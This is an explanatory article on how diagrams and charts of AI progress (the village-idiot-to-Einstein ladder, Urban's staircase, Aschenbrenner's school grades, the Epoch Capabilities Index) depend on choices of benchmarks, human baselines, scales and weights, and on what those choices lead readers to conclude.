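# How AI progress is drawn, from sub-human to superhuman, and how the drawings shape what people conclude

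## Capability scores, human baselines and scales

Diagrams and charts of AI progress compare the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems with those of people. Some show a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans further up and superintelligence at the top. Others show a curve climbing towards a line marked "human", or an irregular shape spreading over a circle that stands for human ability. Researchers, companies, journalists and policy analysts use them to explain how capable the systems are, how fast they are improving and what may come next. Anyone who draws one has to decide what to measure, whom to compare the machine with and what a distance on the page means.

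Those decisions matter more because AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrast as of November 2026. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, had contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Yet several leading models failed to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, or to list the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. *BabyVision* (2026) similarly reports that models that excel at doctoral-level reasoning tests struggle with visual tasks that young children find effortless. It is therefore not obvious which mark should be higher in a picture with one for "AI" and one for "humans".

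### Capability and benchmarks

Capability means how well a system performs a kind of task under stated conditions. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they observe the system's answers to particular questions, usually from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts a ruler, which measures length, with a benchmark, which gives indirect evidence about something abstract, such as mathematical ability, that has no definite metric.

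The scoring rule alone can change the result substantially. *Humanity's First Exam* consists of 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of four closely related prompts, and Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on them repeatedly. Under a lenient rule, which accepts success in any of several attempts, the top five models all scored 100%. Under a strict rule, which requires consistent success across repeated runs and related prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. The lenient rule shows whether a model can do the task at all, while the strict rule is closer to what a user needs to know before leaving the model to work alone.

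The choice of tasks also affects the score. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five trial models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore shows that absurd failures exist, but it exaggerates how common they are on easy questions in general.

Scores also depend on test conditions, including the harness, which is the software that presents the task to a model and carries out its actions. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported two results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% with its own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Someone drawing a chart with a single dot for GPT-6 Astra could honestly put it at either height.

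Tools make a similar difference. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 85 visual puzzles, such as following a tangled rope through all its crossings. Without tools, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. Three people working unaided averaged 96.1%.

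In the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) think tools should count as part of the system, because people use the whole system and developers often do not disclose its parts. They concede that, awkwardly, the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

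Jo and Wilson (2025), in the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, state the difficulty in the terms of psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Its simplest model writes a test score as

φ = θ + ε

where φ is the score, θ the true ability and ε a random error that averages zero. For people this is a tolerable approximation: over many versions of a test, good days and bad days cancel. For an AI system Jo and Wilson add further terms, so that (leaving out the index for each question)

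φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε.

Here s(x) is the shift from the wording of the question, r(h) the shift from settings such as output randomness, and g(c) the shift from context, including any standing instructions. These shifts are systematic. If an evaluator repeats the test a thousand times with the same wording, settings and context, the random error shrinks towards zero but the shifts remain, so the result is very precise but may still be some way from θ.

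Even a stable score can mean less for a machine than for a person. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, performed at or above human level on the American bar exam, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns against inferring that the model could practise law at that level. The exam works for people because those who do well on it tend to have other abilities that lawyers need. Evaluators would have to establish separately that this correlation holds for a language model.

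### Human baselines and the word "superhuman"

A human baseline is the human score that researchers compare an AI score with. A system is superhuman on a task if it scores above a stated baseline and sub-human if it scores below it. The baseline may come from the average adult, a group of experts or the best person alive at the task, so the same AI score can be superhuman against one baseline and sub-human against another. A claim of "superhuman performance" is therefore incomplete without the baseline.

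Researchers long scored game-playing programs on Atari games with a scale on which 0% was random play and 100% was the score of a human player. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls that player a beginner and places the human world records on the same scale, where the median record is about 4,400%. Rainbow, a well-known program of the period, had a median of 200%, or twice the beginner's margin over random play. That made it superhuman compared with the beginner but far below the world records.

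Even when the humans are experts, the baseline can depend on how their results are combined, as Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* illustrates. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation, brought around forty exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists to a competition at MIT to answer questions from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics. They worked in eight teams, with internet access and four and a half hours for 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the strongest system on the benchmark, beat the average team but did worse than the teams combined, a score that counted every problem solved by at least one team. Whether a system that scores between these two baselines is "superhuman" depends on which one is used.

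Baselines vary just as widely in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would exclude people who do not know English. Their percentile-based levels start at the 50th percentile of that group, and they reserve "superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone.

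Restricting the comparison to skilled people changes the result a great deal. A program that writes clumsy Hungarian does better than the world's median adult, who writes none, but worse than almost every Hungarian. Both comparisons are valid. An employer considering replacing a translator needs the skilled baseline. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has the basics of human vision may do better with children as the baseline. *KidVis* (2026), for example, compares 20 models with six- and seven-year-olds.

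After choosing the humans, an evaluator has to test them properly. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to receive the same instructions, answer in the same format and have the same tools. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims about language understanding, recommends that researchers publish how many people answered each question, what training they had and how their answers were combined into one score. The number of people tested limits what researchers can conclude from a baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested only three, who scored 94.1%, 96.5% and 97.6%. Three people are plenty to establish a gap of about 85 points between people and the best model without tools, but far too few to locate the top one per cent of humans. The best human's score is even harder to estimate. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system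 to match the highest scorer in their sample, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The meaning of a score's position on a chart depends on the type of scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Stage III cancer, for example, is more advanced than stage II, but the step from stage I to II is not necessarily equal to the step from II to III. On an interval scale, such as calendar years, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the gap from 1990 to 2000 is as long as the gap from 2010 to 2020. Both examples appear in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025), which follows a classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens.

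Many AI scores are ordinal, though they look like ordinary numbers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) observes that when a grader marks a model's answers from 0 to 10, a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be as big as the step from 4 to 5. Anyone who averages such marks assumes, perhaps without noticing, that they form an interval scale, where all steps are equal.

Equal increases in a score may not be equal gains in ability. Moving from 10% to 20% on a benchmark takes as many extra correct answers as moving from 80% to 90%, but the second move is a bigger gain if the last questions are much harder than the first. Percentiles of people have the same problem. A system that climbs from the 50th percentile to the 59th overtakes as many people as one that climbs from the 90th to the 99th, but the second climb may require far more skill. An illustrator who plots an ordinal score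 on an evenly spaced axis makes these steps look equal, even though the score gives only the order of the systems and not the distances between them.

### Six invented scores

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate these difficulties. An AI and a human reference, such as a typical adult, each receive a score from 0 to 10 on six tasks. The scale for each task puts the human at 5.

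| Task | AI | Human reference | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10 | 5 | AI |
| Coding | 9 | 5 | AI |
| Factual recall | 9 | 5 | AI |
| Running a shop | 4 | 5 | Human |
| Visual puzzles | 3 | 5 | Human |
| Long-term memory | 1 | 5 | Human |

The AI is superhuman on three tasks and sub-human on the other three. Under a rule that needs almost no assumptions, one party is more capable than another if it scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. Neither the AI nor the human meets this condition, so the rule leaves them unranked. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a partial order, which can rank some pairs and leave others incomparable. Incomparable parties are not equal, since equal parties would have the same score on every task.

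This result uses only the order of scores within each row, so it holds even if the scores are not interval measurements. A grader could stretch the top of the arithmetic scale until the AI's 10 became 1,000, and the pair would still be incomparable. Ranking them requires a judgement about what the tasks are worth. A firm that needs only arithmetic and code can rank the AI first, while a shop owner may rank it second. Averaging the six scores also produces a ranking, by treating a point as worth the same on every row.

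The partial order still allows definite statements about progress. If a successor scores 2 on long-term memory and matches the old AI on everything else, it ranks above the old AI without any need to weight the abilities, although it remains incomparable with the human. If it had gained that point of memory but lost a point of factual recall, the two AIs would also be incomparable, and calling the new version better would again require saying for what purpose.

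*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) includes a similar rule in its formal definition of superhuman AI. A superhuman system must outperform the human player in at least one game and must not be outperformed in any. Expert judges must also confirm that its play is never below average. By that standard, the AI in the table fails on three rows, no matter how high its arithmetic score is.

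If "human-level" means having no weak rows, a human-level machine must be at least as good as a human at every skill. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, noted that such a machine would in practice be much better than a human at many of them. The AI in the table qualifies once its three low scores rise to 5. Its scores would then be 10, 9, 9, 5, 5 and 5, and few people would call it merely human-level. AI Impacts also considered a looser meaning, "competitive with a human", for a machine with some superhuman talents and some missing skills, but thought it hard to define usefully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, and in that sense a microscope might count as superhuman.

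### Schematic drawings and charts of measurements

Pictures of AI progress can be schematic drawings or charts of measurements, and the two can look identical. A schematic drawing contains no data. Its maker places the lines and shapes by judgement to explain an idea. In a chart of measurements, the position of each mark comes from a test, which another researcher can repeat and find the mark too high or too low. Some pictures mix the two, for instance by extending a row of measured points with a hand-drawn line.

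A chart can have axes and numbers without reporting measurements. Burnell and colleagues include a figure that plots three hypothetical AI systems against a hypothetical sample of people on ten mental abilities. It illustrates what a result would look like under their method and is not evidence that any existing system has such a profile. The caption makes clear that the data are hypothetical, but someone who sees the figure on a slide without the caption could easily take it for a finding. The accuracy scores from Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, are based on 85 puzzles and a record of who solved them.

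Any drawing of the six invented scores is a schematic too, however exact its numbers. The scores could be drawn as a table, a row of bars or a closed outline, and each might give readers a different impression of the same AI. That would be a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by how the same information is presented. For example, people who are told that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients tend to favour it more than people who are told that 400 of the 600 will die.

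## The ladder from below human to above human

The simplest drawing of AI progress is the ladder, which illustrators show as a single line or a staircase. The best-known examples date from 2008 to 2024. They lead readers to much the same prediction, that a machine that reaches the level of the least intelligent human will soon pass the most intelligent. Most contain no measurements, so the prediction depends on where the illustrator put the marks.

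### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, published his version in the May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He begins with the everyday scale of intelligence, a horizontal line from "village idiot" to "Einstein". He considers this view parochial, since people deal socially only with other people, and draws a longer line. Mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, with the two humans side by side. The line continues to the right, towards imaginary minds such as a computer the size of Jupiter.

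Yudkowsky justifies the spacing by anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so he regards the differences between them as minor adjustments to one design, and the gap between the village idiot and a chimpanzee as far larger. But a chimpanzee has all three parts too, so the list does not establish which gap is bigger. He also gives no unit for the distance between two brain designs. A small difference in design could also make a large difference in ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who adopted Yudkowsky's scale, attributes the great leap in thinking since our last common ancestor with the apes to relatively minor changes in brain size and organisation (*Superintelligence*, 2014).

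In the comments at Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, one reader soon suggested that the line could measure the "sentience quotient", a logarithmic scale that puts all humans at around +13 and leaves room for superintelligence up to 50. Another objected that the quotient measures information processing, not intelligence.

The spacing has been disputed from the start. Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and thought Einstein should be "way off on the right". Neither man had a measurement that could settle the matter. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, because he had read about planet-sized minds in science fiction at twelve, though he concedes that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

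Even writers who share Yudkowsky's concerns have spaced the marks differently. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an invented scale, loosely modelled on IQ, that gives rats 10 points, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, though it warns that IQ does not work this way. The village idiot is 30 points above the chimp and 140 below Einstein, whereas on Yudkowsky's line the chimp is much further from the village idiot than Einstein is. The order is the same on both scales, but the FAQ's spacing suggests that a machine would spend much longer in the human range.

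In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom draws the line as a railway, with the stop for superhuman machines just a short distance beyond the one for human-level machines. He says the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". He gave a rough timeline in a 2015 talk (quoted in Haas, 2015, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*). AI starts at zero and takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. "A few moments later" it is beyond Ed Witten, a celebrated physicist who takes Einstein's place at the clever end. Bostrom cites no test of mouse-level or chimpanzee-level intelligence, so the order and spacing of the stages are his own judgement.

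### Urban's staircase

Tim Urban popularised the idea in a two-part article on his blog, Wait But Why. The first part, *The AI Revolution* (2015), came out on 22 January. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) calls his drawings the most famous depictions of AI suddenly overtaking people. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quotes Urban's explanation of the mechanism, in which an AI at the level of the village idiot improves its own intelligence until it reaches Einstein's level, which makes the next improvement easier and larger.

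The second part of Wait But Why (2015) shows a staircase of "biological cognitive capacity", with humans on one step. Urban asks readers to imagine a machine two steps above them. It would be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees, and people could not understand what it did even if it tried to explain. He suggests that a machine might take years to climb one step from the chimpanzee's level, but only hours per step once it is two steps above humans. At ten steps above, it might be climbing four steps every second.

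All of this is assertion, and Urban hedges much of it with "might" and "perhaps". He names no test for placing a species on one step rather than another. The drawing also gives the steps a regular size, which nobody has measured. Because it puts all humans on a single step, it omits the differences between people that Yudkowsky and Bostrom rely on.

Most of the experts surveyed in the same article expected a far slower climb than the staircase shows, which a reader who remembers only the drawing will miss. Urban reports a 2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Urban guessed that the midpoint was twenty years.

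### Aschenbrenner's school grades

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added numbers to the ladder in his 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening part of *Situational Awareness*. His chart shows "effective compute" rising over time. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms, so a method that achieves the same performance with a tenth of the calculation counts as a tenfold increase. The scale is logarithmic, and each equal step up is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude. On the right-hand side, he labels GPT-2 (2019) a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) a smart high schooler. He extends the line upwards to "Automated AI Researcher/Engineer?"

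Aschenbrenner bases the training compute up to GPT-4 on estimates from Epoch AI, which put GPT-2 at about 4 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. This is an increase of roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times, and he adds one or two orders of magnitude for better algorithms, which he infers from public information. The line after GPT-4 is an extrapolation. He expects compute and algorithms each to keep adding about half an order of magnitude a year, and so projects another increase of about 100,000 times in four years. The caption describes the figures as rough estimates and notes that the chart omits "unhobbling", his word for tools and other improvements that let a model use abilities it already has. His forecast of automated researchers relies on those gains as well.

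The school grades have much weaker support, since they are based mainly on what impressed people about each model when it appeared. GPT-2 could write a passable story about unicorns but had trouble counting to five. The case for GPT-4's grade is better, because it outscored the vast majority of high schoolers on standard exams. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison "highly imperfect" and GPT-4 "somewhat uneven", but he attributes most of its weaknesses to obvious constraints that developers will remove. A critique in Lawfare lists the claim that GPT-4 is as smart as a bright high schooler as the argument's first "leap of faith".

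Even if every label is right, school grades are an ordinal scale, which ranks levels of ability without measuring the distances between them. Aschenbrenner expects a second jump as big as the one from preschooler to high schooler, and expects it to produce something like an AI researcher. That follows only if the two jumps are equal in ability as well as in compute, and the chart contains evidence only about compute.

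### The argument behind the ladder

The pictures differ in detail, but the argument that they carry has four steps:

1. Minds can be put in order along a single line, from less intelligent to more intelligent.
2. The differences between humans fill only a short stretch of that line.
3. AI moves along the line at a steady pace, or an increasing one.
4. AI will therefore pass from dull to brilliant, by human standards, in a short time.

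The conclusion comes from dividing distance by speed. Suppose AI takes 60 years to reach the village idiot, and the stretch from there to Einstein is one-thirtieth as long as the distance already covered. At the same speed, AI would cross it in two years. If the stretch were half as long as the distance already covered, as it could be on a scale like the one in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, the crossing would take 30 years. The result depends on the ratio of the two distances, which in these pictures is chosen by the illustrator.

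Bostrom has a further reason to expect a quick crossing, which does not depend on the spacing. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who led an online reading group on his book, sets it out in *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom writes the speed of progress as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. He expects effort to grow once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and talent. Later comes what he calls the crossover, where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and from then on each gain speeds up the next. He also expects recalcitrance to stay level or fall. He concludes that the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take somewhere between minutes and years, though he does not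 exclude decades. His book illustrates this with a rising curve, whose shape Grace takes to be an example and not a prediction.

The equation is true by definition, so the dispute is about what happens to its two terms. Grace doubts the argument and uses Google to show how weak the feedback can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement will arrive only very slightly sooner. A commenter in the reading group questions the idea that a new human-level AI could leap ahead by reading the whole internet, since it would presumably have read most of it on the way to human level.

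### How long machines took to cross the human range

The claim that humans fill a short stretch of the ladder can be compared with history, at least for particular tasks. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long AI would need to get from normal human ability to Einstein's. She found that the usual argument for "not long at all", based on brain size, does not work straightforwardly, though a more careful version might. AI Impacts then looked up how long machines had taken to get from beginner to champion in several fields.

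*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives the results for chess, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) covers the board game Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers image recognition, using a test in which a person or program has five guesses at what a photograph shows.

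| Field | Before human beginner level | From beginner to top human level | After that, up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years (1957–2006) | 14 years |
| Go | Less than 19 years (from 1968) | More than 30 years (before 1987–2017) | 3 years |
| Image recognition | More than 14 years (from 1998 or earlier) | 3 years (2012–2015) | 5 years |

AI Impacts found that programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at English draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to a high professional level at the video game StarCraft.

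Chess is the most informative case because its rating system, Elo, comes close to an interval scale. Anywhere on the scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record. The first complete chess program had a rating of about 800 in 1957, and by 2020 the best program was rated 3558. The human range therefore covers about three-quarters of the improvement in chess programs over those 63 years, a far larger share than the tiny gap on Yudkowsky's line.

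The ratings fit the idea of steady progress much better. The top machine rating rose by an average of about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and by about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. These averages are approximate. The 1957 rating comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec whose sources AI Impacts could not find, and computers and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents. Still, progress does not seem to have sped up dramatically as programs passed the best humans.

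The end date for chess also depends on what counts as superhuman. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, but AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka received a higher rating than any human. Even with the earlier date, the crossing took 40 years.

Progress in image recognition looks more like the ladder, with a long approach and then a crossing of the human range in only three years. But the human range used for it is narrower than the one for chess. For the lower end, AI Impacts had five untrained people try the test, and their median accuracy was 81%. The upper end, 94.9%, is the score of the better of two annotators who had practised. Hardly anyone labels photographs competitively, so nobody knows how well an exceptionally talented person could score. If chess researchers had set the upper end at a keen amateur with some practice, the crossing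 in chess would have looked much shorter too. In other fields the lower end is the problem. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which set out to extend this research, found that developers had tested some programs only against experts.

A defender of the ladder can fairly reply that these were specialised programs, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom were talking about general intelligence. Also, small groups wrote many of the early game programs by hand, with little computing power. Going from below human level to above it can take decades because the distance is long or because progress is slow, and a large industry may cover the same distance much faster.

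Language models provide some evidence for that. Aschenbrenner points out that on many exams, OpenAI's models went from well below the median human with GPT-3.5 to the top of the human range with GPT-4, the next step. On MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, a computer science doctoral student who was not fond of mathematics scored 40%. The best model score rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% in mid-2022 and above 90% by 2024.

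Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly estimates, partly from exam results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about one standard deviation of human ability, with large error bars. At Aschenbrenner's pace of about one tenfold increase a year, a model that started two standard deviations below the human average would be four above it after six years. That is far faster than progress in chess, but much slower than Bostrom's "few moments". The estimate assumes that exam scores reflect general ability, which is doubtful for a machine.

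### One line for uneven abilities

Every crossing time in the table is for a single task. Drawing one ladder for a general system also assumes that its abilities rise more or less together. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a conference talk in October 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology criticised Aschenbrenner's chart for making this assumption, and called its column of school grades "my least favorite Y-axis of all time". No school grade describes the models in her preceding example, which answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but could not reliably say whether two lines crossed once or twice. She thought her three-year-old might manage the line task within a year.

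Toner mainly objects to what the straight line implies about the future. Aschenbrenner extends it from "smart high schooler" to "automated AI researcher", which assumes that the present gaps in AI's abilities will close along the way. She accepts that he may be right, and that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. But she thinks there are reasons for the unevenness to last, and she would rather people asked which abilities will arrive first and how far apart they will come.

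Other critics want people to stop making intelligence-scale graphs altogether, because they think humans and AI cannot share a scale with only one dimension. In 2025 one user asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401. The same model could write computer code, as well as letters in German and Japanese. It is hard to imagine a person with those skills who could not count the words on a page. Comparing animals raises the same problem. A chimpanzee would probably beat an athletic human at choosing a safe route through the treetops, and it is not clear where that should put either of them on the ladder.

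Examples like the 269 words tend to date quickly. Another user soon gave the same task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Language models also process text in chunks that do not always match words, which makes counting words harder for them and could explain the failure. But the critics' point does not depend on any one mistake, because a newer model can count the words correctly and still be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

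The best way to defend the ladder is to accept all this and point to the timescale. Suppose AI goes from being worse than humans at almost everything to being better at almost everything in less than five years. A single line would then show little about the years in between, but it would describe the trend over a few decades well enough. On the six invented scores, the AI would start below the human on nearly every row and finish above on nearly every row. Changing how the tasks are weighted would therefore rarely change the ranking at either end, and the two would be hard to rank only in the middle.

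Whether this defence works depends on how long the mixed period lasts, when machines beat people at some tasks and fail at others. It lasted a long time for specialised programs, which passed the best humans at chess in 2006 but at Go only in 2017. General models may catch up on many tasks at once, but their mixed period has already lasted several years. In 2023, GPT-4 beat most high schoolers at exams while failing at simpler things, and in November 2026 Kelly and colleagues still found leading models that miscounted coffee mugs. A single line may be good enough for someone asking whether machines will eventually outdo people at most tasks, but an employer deciding this year which jobs to hand over needs to know which tasks the models still fail at.

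## Reducing many abilities to one number

A vertical axis labelled "capability" gives each system a single height, so whoever draws it must first turn many abilities into one number. The axis can fairly show that one system is ahead of another if their ranking would stay the same under any sensible choice of tasks and weights. Claims about distance or speed need more than a ranking. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that calling a new model a big leap requires an interval scale, which has equal steps. Marks of 6/10 and 4/10 on a maths test don't show that the first pupil is 50% better at mathematics. If the chart has a line marked "human", the scale must also apply to people as well as machines.

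### How the weights decide the ranking

In the six invented scores, the AI had 10, 9 and 9 on its strong tasks and 4, 3 and 1 on its weak ones, against 5 throughout for the human. Four ways of combining the scores give these results:

| Rule | AI | Human | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.0 | 5 | AI |
| Average with the three weak tasks counted twice | 4.89 | 5 | Human |
| Geometric mean | 4.62 | 5 | Human |
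| Plain average after compressing the top of each scale | 4.92 | 5 | Human |

Counting the three weak tasks twice gives a weighted average of (10 + 9 + 9 + 2 × (4 + 3 + 1)) / 9, or 4.89. The ranking reverses once those tasks count about 1.86 times as much as the others, so two people with mildly different priorities can disagree about which party is ahead.

The geometric mean is the sixth root of the product of the six scores. Low scores pull it down sharply, which suits jobs where a single failure spoils the rest, such as programming, where brilliant code is of little use if the programmer forgets what the customer asked for.

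The last row leaves the weights unchanged but halves every distance above 5 on the scale, so that the AI's 10 becomes 7.5 and each 9 becomes 7. The AI's average now falls below the human's, although the AI still beats the human on the same three tasks and loses on the same three. If the original scores were only ordinal, the new ones are equally valid.

### The general factor

The weights matter much less if abilities rise and fall together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor, called *g*, accounts for the pattern. AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories, where 1 would mean two benchmarks rank the models identically.

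Principal component analysis measures how far one number can go in summarising such scores. Imagine a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, with every column put on a common scale. The method finds the weighted sum of the columns that preserves as much as possible of the variation between the rows. This sum is the first principal component. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, its share of the total variation is

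(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

If twelve benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first principal component would account for one-twelfth of the variance in their standardized scores, or about 8%. If every pair correlated at 0.79, it would account for about 81%. Factor analysis, a method closely related to principal component analysis, tries to separate what the benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each.

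Researchers have applied these methods to several collections of models. The table below includes results from Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer discusses. Zhu counts the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations.

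| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation captured by one component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Krakauer puts the usual figure for human tests at 40% to 60%, so the models seem to differ along one line more than people do. Part of the reason is that the models span several years, during which developers improved nearly everything at once. A group of six-year-olds and adults would also show a strong general factor, because the adults would score higher on almost every test. Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting the part of each score that release date predicts. The first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty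 range included no fall at all. Model size can have the same effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on a leaderboard of open models appeared to be largely a stand-in for size.

The general factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models for step-by-step reasoning. The earlier group had eight models and the later group had four, so this is weak evidence at best.

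A single component also captures less of the variation when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component captured about half the variation in a broad collection of benchmarks. The second component, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title.

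The same article offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. The difference matters to anyone extrapolating from a chart, because a rising score is a reason to expect gains on untested tasks in the deep world, but in the contingent world those tasks may not improve until someone pays for the training.

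### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. By mid-2026 Epoch AI was combining 41 benchmarks in it. A plain average would not work, because few models have taken all the tests and old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models. Epoch instead borrows item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Its central equation is

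expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the available results. Models that have taken both an old and a new benchmark link the two, much as a pupil who sat two papers helps an examiner to compare them.

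Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI sets the size of an ECI point by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale, so it makes no sense to call a model with 165 points 10% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch describes an ECI value on its own as "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected benchmark scores.

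Lewis's deeper objection is that the distances between models depend on the S-shaped curve in the equation, which Epoch chose because it is standard. Under that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Another curve could fit the data equally well and space the models differently. Lewis accepts that the broad picture would hold under a different curve, and that higher-scoring models are probably better in some general sense. It is therefore much safer to use the index to rank models than to measure how far apart they are.

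When two models are close, even their ranking can depend on which benchmarks are used. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics benchmarks, but on software engineering benchmarks Fable leads by 167 to 164. Gaps this small can also come from noise. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography* and warn that total leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise, which makes it unclear when a ranking reflects a real difference.

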